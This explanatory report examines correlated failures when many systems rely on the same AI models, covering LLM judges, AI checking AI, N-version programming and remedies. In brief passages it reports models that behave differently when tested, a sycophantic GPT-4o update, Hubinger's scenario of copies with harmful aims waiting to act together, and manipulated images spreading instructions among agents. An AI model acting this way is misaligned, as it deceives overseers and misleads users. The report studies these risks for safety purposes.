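The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes this to the cost of training, which only well-funded developers can afford. But it notes that new developers such as DeepSeek had recently built leading models more cheaply, so the number of suppliers could grow.

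AI can be widely used without controlling essential services. A hospital can manage without a chatbot that drafts letters, but it may not be able to manage without a model that sets drug doses. As noted earlier, most uses of AI in banks still involve limited autonomy. The premise therefore seems true of AI use in general but not yet of control over essential services.

Dependence can grow quickly, though. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Amazon made its coding agent Kiro mandatory for most of its engineers and cut many corporate jobs. In March 2026, its online store had several outages within days. Internal documents linked the outages to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

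### Do all the copies fail?

Exact copies have the same parameters, but they receive different instructions and information, and their answers are partly random. In the prediction-market experiment described earlier, the errors of ten copies had a correlation of 0.70, not 1. However, a catastrophe may not require every copy to fail. If a condition gives each of 1,000 copies a 30% chance of failing, about 300 will fail when it occurs.

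Hubinger's argument also has to hold for models that companies have adapted. One critic replied that safety depends heavily on this adaptation, which will differ between uses. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, adapting it only determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Experiments on adapted models partly support both sides. Many cognitive biases survived further training, but when a model would give in to a user depended more on later training than on the base model. None of these experiments tested long-term aims, which matter most to Hubinger's argument.

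Separately developed models can also share flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs, although some of the overlap is probably because some inputs were harder than others.

### Rare conditions that reach many copies at once

Suppose a flaw appears in one task out of a million. A developer who runs 100,000 random tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the model's copies then handle 100 million tasks a day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day. Wide use therefore quickly exposes flaws that appear in scattered tasks, often before they do great harm. The argument for catastrophe depends on a condition that almost no copy encounters until many encounter it at once, as in the crises that Christiano describes.

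There is good evidence that tests miss flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes language models that researchers trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly on benchmarks to more reliable models. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

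In spring 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. According to the blogger prue (2025) in *AI in Government*, OpenAI blamed changes to the training rewards, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and admitted that it had no specific test for this problem before release. The update shows how one developer's change can reach a huge number of users at once. But the flaw was easy to notice, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

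Christiano and Hubinger both doubt that warnings will always come before a catastrophe. Christiano suggests that if developers are good at fixing small failures, society may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response. Hubinger adds that copies of a model with harmful aims might all behave well until they could succeed together. A critic of Hubinger replied that a less capable system might misbehave before it could succeed, or researchers might demonstrate the problem convincingly. Both could happen, the critic argued, even if all the systems were alike.

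A flaw can also spread from one copy to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through ordinary exchanges among up to a million AI agents. The number of rounds needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, for example, it grows from one to a million in about 20 rounds. Real agents may be less closely connected than those in the simulation.

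Errors can build up without an attacker. The same report describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but after the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. A system that relies on a chain of rewrites like this may act on false information even if its own reasoning is sound.

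### Can people take over in time?

Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand a cascade of failures without a large and probably expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, problems are also difficult to fix after deployment, partly because repairs disrupt operations.

The joint failures described so far were recoverable. At Cloudflare and Equifax, for example, engineers could find the fault with tools that still worked. A failure that also disabled the AI systems engineers use for repairs would take longer to fix.

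How much time people have to take over when a model fails depends on the work. A clinic can keep notes on paper for a day, but grid operators must balance electricity supply and demand continuously. The premise that people could not take over in time is probably the weakest today, since people still do or supervise most essential work. It becomes more plausible as organizations automate more and lose the staff who can do the work by hand.

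### When one model checks another

People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so developers often use one model to check another. This helps only if the checker notices the other model's errors. Goel and colleagues used the chance-adjusted measure described earlier to test how similarity between models affects such checks.

In their first experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy objectively. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were lower but still significant, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model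 judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

The judges may have accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, as the judge in the study by Kim and colleagues did. They could have done this without recognizing or preferring a similar style.

Goel and colleagues next tested *weak-to-strong* training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. In this method, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. Researchers use it to study whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%.

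The larger model gained most from training on the smaller model's labels when the two models were least alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this reflects the smaller model's initial lead in accuracy, since a student has more to learn from a much better teacher. Controlling for that lead weakened the correlation to −0.35, but differences in knowledge still seem to matter. On questions that the smaller model got right but the larger model missed even after training on the correct labels, training the larger model on the smaller model's labels gave 42.2% accuracy.

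Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI checks will become less informative as people rely on them more. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The later reanalysis by Jo and coauthors suggests that difficulty may explain more than they thought. Goel and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice tests.

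### Later results on judges

Several studies have since tested whether models favor their own or related models' answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge answers from all four, although no model judged its own text. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since the effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. *CAREBench* (2026) also found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly more lenient toward their own families' answers about child safety.

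A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often chose that one too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, and about half of the earlier results were no longer significant. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model that judged its own summaries, but its test could have missed a small effect.

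A judge model that doesn't favor any particular model can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of one leading model and one weaker open model had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models were right in 66% of cases, while the three leading models were right in 92%.

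Choosing a checker involves a trade-off between accuracy and independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this trade-off in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by giving 15 open models true and false claims.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the earlier formula for error correlation, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Making both models slightly more accurate, so that each accepts 17% of false claims, reduces it to 8.0% if the correlation stays at 0.36.

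The experiment found much the same. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A different model can still help find errors in longer work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from using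 two different reviewers.

### When agreement looks like confirmation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, calls this kind of joint failure in a team of AI agents *monoculture collapse*. Its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a bank detects fraud with five agents, all adapted from the same model. Criminals find a pattern of wording that the model always misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

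Suppose five agents review a set of suspicious payments, 10% of which are fraudulent. Each agent misses 20% of the frauds and raises no false alarms. If their errors are independent, about one in 28,000 of the payments that all five clear is fraudulent. If they all miss the same frauds, it is about one in 46, the same as with a single agent. A manager who sees five approvals and wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 600.

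Agents can also agree because they influence each other, which the report calls *conformity bias*. Separating the agents can reduce this bias, but it doesn't remove a blind spot they all had from the start.

According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, shared failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement. It often is, but contradictions reveal some shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell without knowing which claim is false. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method cannot detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

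### The case for using one model

If a model is sound, every copy of it is sound. If any one model could cause a catastrophe, a society that uses five different models has to get all five right instead of just one. If each has an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one is dangerous is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

Examiners can also study one model more thoroughly than five, because they don't have to divide their time. When one copy fails in use, they learn something about all the copies, and a correction helps every copy.

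Hubinger's post contains another argument for similarity, although he thinks similarity mainly raises the stakes for the first system. If all advanced systems are alike, safe ones won't have to bargain or fight with unsafe ones. His critic doubted that similarity prevents conflict, since people are very alike and still fight.

Nuclear security offers a comparison. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards to nuclear facilities may make them less secure, partly because each new guard is another person who might help a thief. Extra protection can therefore bring new dangers, though this doesn't mean that fewer guards are always safer.

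### When variety helps

Whether variety helps depends on how many systems have to fail before the harm occurs. If $n$ models each have an independent probability $p$ of a dangerous flaw, the probability that at least $k$ of them have one is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Suppose again that each model starts with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. Testers who spend all their time on one model find and fix such a flaw 90% of the time, which leaves a 1% risk. If they divide the same time among five models, and each additional hour is as likely as the last to reveal a remaining flaw, they find and fix only about 37% of the flaws, which leaves each model with a 6.3% risk.

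| Harm occurs if dangerous flaws affect | One model used everywhere | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five systems | 1% | 27.8% |
| At least two | 1% | 3.5% |
| At least three | 1% | 0.23% |
| All five | 1% | 0.0001% |

In this example, using one well-tested model for all five systems is much safer than using a variety of models when a single failure is enough to cause harm, and it remains safer when two failures are needed. Using a variety of models is safer when at least three of the five systems must fail.

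A payment network or a food supply chain is closer to the lower rows, because working systems can take over some of the work of those that fail. But if a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, four other models behaving well doesn't undo the harm. AI systems with harmful aims could belong in either group. If one such system could seize control alone, variety among models raises the risk of disaster. If it would need help from most other systems, variety makes it more likely that some will be safe and can help people resist.

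Real models' failures are not independent, so using different models protects less than the lower rows suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions in each of two test sets, far more than their average pairwise correlation would predict. The discrepancy remained when the comparison included only one model per company. Some of those questions may have been too hard for any model, but the reason for a shared failure hardly matters in an emergency. If the five models in the table also had a 0.5% chance of a flaw common to them all, the risk of losing all five would be about 0.5% instead of one in a million.

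If a model can act only with a checker's approval, both must fail before a harmful action goes through. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that layering safety techniques adds protection only to the extent that their failures are not correlated. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action in 1% of cases. If the checker is a copy of the model and approves 90% of those actions, harm gets through in 0.9% of cases. If it is a different, weaker model that approves only 40% of them, harm gets through in 0.4%. But if the checker can also act on its own, for example by shutting down a power plant, its failure alone could also cause harm.

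## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

In the earlier example, five systems share a component that errs on 5% of cases, and all five fail together on about 5%. Cutting the component's error rate to 1% would reduce joint failures about fivefold. Giving each system its own component could nearly eliminate them, but only if the components erred independently. Software engineers tested whether ordinary programs meet that condition decades before language models existed.

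### Writing the same program several times

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

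Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

Hard inputs can explain part of such an overlap, but the programmers also made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong result because of rounding. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults, so recruiting at a second university gave little protection. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may help less than they would if programs failed independently, not that they are useless.

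*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the 48 programs mentioned earlier, which AI agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The main mistake was again geometric. Many programs, in all three languages, used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

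Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and on at most 419. Voting therefore removed most of the errors unique to one program but left about 400 that several programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, covering 224 programming problems and 12 language models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. Failures overlapped even more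 on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle.

Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made writing them far cheaper. The buyer still has to run and maintain them all.

### The dispute over Microsoft

Security experts have had the same argument about operating systems. In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this endangered society because a worm that could enter one computer could enter nearly all of them. They distinguished redundancy from diversification. Spare copies protect against random faults but not against an attack that works on every copy.

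Dave Aucsmith replied in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer, that diversity has a cost. An airline standardizes its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, instead of buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

One of the report's own authors later moved part of the way toward that view. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still thought monoculture dangerous but listed three flaws in the argument:

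- Computers with the same software differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Two systems need more expertise than one, and experts can secure a single system better than less expert staff can secure two.
- Two is little better than one. The potatoes of South America owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties, and a network with two operating systems is open to attacks on either.

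The last point applies to AI suppliers, with a qualification. A company that can switch to a second supplier during an outage needs only one of the two to work, so even one alternative helps a lot. But if both models can read customer records, an attacker needs to fool only one of them, so the second supplier adds risk. For ordinary mistakes, a second supplier helps, but less than in an outage, because rival models share many errors.

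Engineers can also create variety artificially. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced that year that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that an attack that worked on one copy might fail on the next. *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, a workshop report by Birman and Schneider, concluded that such variation could stop some attacks on flaws in the software itself. It recommended a monoculture against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts can choose the settings once for everyone. Scrambling doesn't help against a wrong calculation, because every scrambled copy still computes the same result. Rewording the instructions to a language model also takes little effort, but it did almost nothing to reduce shared failures in the programming tests.

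### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Adding models to a vote eventually stops helping if their errors are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for equally accurate models. Suppose a hidden score determines whether each model errs, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

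$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. For models that are 90% accurate, the limit is 3.5% if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.5% if $\rho$ is 0.25. Finding less similar models is then worth more than adding any number of similar ones.

Real models also differ in accuracy, and a simple vote weights them equally. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't show which one. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option.

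Choosing models that differ from one another produces a modest gain. Tieman and Markou compared all 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models and picked the 200 that differed most in how they constructed answers to unrelated prompts. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and slightly more right answers (72.4 against 71.6). The selection adds little computation, since both kinds of group run five models. But when the researchers required four of the five models to agree, the more varied groups left more questions unanswered.

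### Training models to fail on different people

A vendor that serves five lenders could try to give them models that are wrong about different applicants. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine when a vendor with only one dataset can do this. In their setting, a learning algorithm uses one set of labeled examples to produce $k$ models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. Each model must be accurate overall, and the aim is to minimize the chance that all $k$ are wrong about the same person.

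Let $q_x$ be the probability that a newly trained model is wrong about a person $x$. If the error comes from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, retraining with new choices may correct it. If the dataset is unrepresentative of people like $x$, every model trained on it is likely to make the same error.

The paper's main guarantee covers algorithms with a property called *pointwise replicability*. An algorithm is $\rho$-pointwise replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, two datasets from the same population lead to the same answer about $x$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. (Here $\rho$ is not a correlation.) This seems like the opposite of variety. But it means that the answer depends mainly on the random choices, and the vendor can change those for each lender. If $q_x$ is below one half, then for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of datasets,

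$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models are wrong about } x) \le (2q_x + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

The proof uses a table for person $x$, with a row for each set of random choices and a column for each possible dataset. Each cell records whether the resulting model is right.

1. Replicability means that the cells in a row are nearly all the same.
2. A share $q_x$ of all cells are wrong. A mostly wrong row has errors in more than half its cells, so at most a share $2q_x$ of the rows can be mostly wrong.
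3. In most columns, no more than a share $\sqrt{\rho}$ of the cells differ from the usual answer in their row.
4. With a dataset from one of those columns, each new training run is wrong with probability at most $2q_x + \sqrt{\rho}$. The runs use separate random choices, so the probabilities multiply.

If $q_x$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.01, the bound for five models is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. It holds for at least 90% of datasets but may fail for the others. A smaller $\rho$ would cover more datasets, but the amount of data needed grows roughly as $1/\rho^2$ or faster.

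Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer, in most cases, the simpler method of training each model on its own part of the data. If each part has $n$ examples, the chance that all $k$ models are wrong about $x$ is $q_x^k$. This requires $k$ times as much data, or makes the models less accurate if the vendor has to divide the data it already has.

No method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants belongs to a group of reliable borrowers with unusual records. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that, in the worst case, reducing the joint error for such a person to $\gamma$ requires more data than ordinary accuracy, by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$.

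A shared pretrained model creates another limit, because new random choices in later training generally can't correct failures that come from the pretrained model. Let $q_{x,B}$ be the error rate for $x$ among models built on a pretrained model $B$. The chance that all $k$ models fail on $x$ is $\mathbb{E}_B[q_{x,B}^k]$ when they share $B$, and $(\mathbb{E}_B[q_{x,B}])^k$ when each has its own. The first is never smaller than the second, and it is much larger if a few pretrained models lead to high error rates for $x$.

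The guarantees also assume that one learning algorithm produces all the models and makes separate random choices for each. A lender that trains its own model gets no guarantee about overlap with models its rivals bought elsewhere. The results are theorems about yes-or-no questions with a fixed right answer, so it is still unknown how well they carry over to real credit data or to language models.

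### Drawing lots

Decision-makers that share a model can still reach different decisions if they leave some of them to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose this for goods that not everyone who deserves them can have. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person can have a *claim* to a good, based for example on need or merit, even when someone else has a stronger one. If only some people can receive the good, fairness requires giving the others a chance. In a weighted lottery, a person with claim $c_i$ has probability

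$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

of being the next one chosen, where the sum covers everyone not yet selected.

A full lottery could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with it instead of one with a 99% chance, which few people would want. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. In one simulation, each decision-maker accepted a quarter of candidates and drew lots for half of its places. The expected quality of its choices fell by about 2%, while the share of people whom everyone rejected fell by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

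A lottery reduced accuracy even less on Swiss records from 2003, where the task was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, only about 63% of the people selected were in that group. Drawing lots for half of the places lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because the models could barely distinguish people near the cutoff. It would be larger with more accurate predictions.

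Hedden and Raghavan argue that a lottery can spread interviews more widely, although a fixed number of jobs still leaves the same number of people without one. Suppose three employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants and each interviews the top 24. The other 76 get no interview. If each employer instead interviews the top 12 and picks 12 more at random from the next 24, an average of 67 applicants get no interview. This requires the employers to draw separately. If the vendor that supplies the ranking draws once and sends every employer the same result, 76 applicants again get no interview.

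Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single shared algorithm can include randomness, so wanting a lottery is not a reason to have many algorithms. A lottery also suits only some decisions. Jain and colleagues reject it for criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others. It would be equally unsuitable for diagnosis, where a random answer makes one patient worse off without helping another.

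### Making the shared component safer

Schneier recommends guarding shared infrastructure instead of building several versions of it. This approach suits components that few companies can afford to build.

The cheapest protection is probably to rerun old cases through each update before releasing it. Suppose an update wrongly changes 1 credit score in 300. A bureau that recalculates 2,000 stored files and compares the results with the old scores has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one wrong change. This check could well have revealed Equifax's faulty code in 2022 before lenders received any scores. It is less useful when an update is supposed to change many results, because someone has to decide which changes are errors.

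In a *staged update*, the supplier gives the new version to a small share of users and waits before releasing it to the rest. This works well for crashes. If Cloudflare had sent its oversized file to a few machines first, those would have crashed, but the rest could have kept running. It works less well for silent errors, which can pass through every stage if nobody checks the output. Staging also delays urgent security fixes.

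Customers can protect themselves by *version pinning*, staying on a fixed version until they have tested the next one. Researchers who used Perspective could not do this when Jigsaw retrained it. But a pinned version keeps its flaws, and the supplier may eventually withdraw it.

A repair to a shared component can reach every user at once if the new version fits the systems built on it. Schlarmann and colleagues achieved this with CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (2024). An attacker can change a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to move its embedding a long way. The researchers retrained the image encoder to keep the embedding of an altered picture $z$ close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the unaltered picture $x$:

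$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_x\ \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker can change any pixel. Swapping in the new encoder made vision-language models such as LLaVA much harder to attack, and the rest of each model needed no retraining. However, the models performed somewhat worse on ordinary pictures.

Downstream systems didn't need retraining because ordinary pictures kept roughly their old embeddings. But the method can't separate pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses, because it trains the new encoder to reproduce their old, nearly identical embeddings. Moving those embeddings apart would mean retraining the downstream systems.

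A faulty or malicious update reaches users the same way a repair does, so a supplier that can quickly fix a component for everyone can break it just as quickly. The ability to return to the previous version therefore matters as much as the speed of release.

### Limiting the damage

A system can survive an error in a shared component if it has another source of information. A lender can look at an applicant's bank statements as well as the credit score, and a vision-language model can use a second encoder. As the five-system example showed, even a source that catches half of the component's errors makes joint failures much rarer. The source has to be independent, because two scores calculated from the same faulty payment records will agree.

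When two sources differ, the system needs a safe way to respond. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed. Knight and Leveson describe both cases and warn that the comparison cannot detect an error that both programs make.

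A lender has no safe default equivalent to a red signal, since refusing everyone is itself harmful, so its fallback is usually a person. Suppose two systems each make yes-or-no decisions and are wrong 10% of the time, and staff review every case where they disagree. If the systems' errors are independent, staff review 18% of cases, and both systems are wrong on 1%. If the systems share the component from the five-system example, staff review only 9.5% of cases, but both systems are wrong on 5.3%. Sharing the component reduces review costs and makes the systems look more reliable, but about five times as many errors get through.

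Fallbacks can also fail together. If every bank plans to switch to the same second supplier during an outage, that supplier has to handle all their traffic at once.

Finally, organizations could report failures in a form that others can compare. One model is the US nuclear regulator's database of common-cause failures. A version for AI would have to record which cases failed and which components each system used. Firms have reasons to resist, since the records could expose customers' data, trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers could use.

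Auditors can avoid some of these problems by sending the same invented cases to many firms, as economists did with fictitious job applications. This method needs no private records, and it can reveal a shared error even when each firm's own results look normal. It can't find errors that occur only in real customers' files, such as those in Equifax's scores.

The table shows what each remedy can do about the three main kinds of failure.

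| Remedy | Outages | Silent errors | Deliberate corruption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers or models | Strong, if they run on separate infrastructure | Partial, because many errors are common | Partial, and each model is another target | Running and maintaining them all |
| Training for variety | None | Good for errors due to chance in training, none for missing data | Little, if all models learn from the corrupted data | More data, or less accurate models |
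| Partial lotteries | None | Spread the errors near a cutoff over more people | Little | Some accuracy |
| Testing and staged updates | Good for faulty updates | Good for errors that the tests measure | Partial, because hidden triggers can pass tests | Slower improvements and fixes |
| Version pinning | Good only with a local copy | Keeps out new errors and keeps old ones | Blocks a corrupted update but delays security fixes | Maintaining old versions |
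| Upstream repair | Restores service for everyone | Corrects later results but not past decisions | Strong once someone finds the flaw | Possible retraining of downstream systems |
| A second input | Good, if the system can run on it alone | Good where the two inputs disagree | Good, unless the attacker controls both | Collecting and checking more information |
| Fallback procedures | Strong, with enough trained staff | Only after something detects the error | Only after something detects the attack | Spare capacity and regular practice |
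| Joint failure reporting | Identifies common suppliers | Finds errors that one firm cannot see | Helps trace a common source | Privacy and commercial secrecy |
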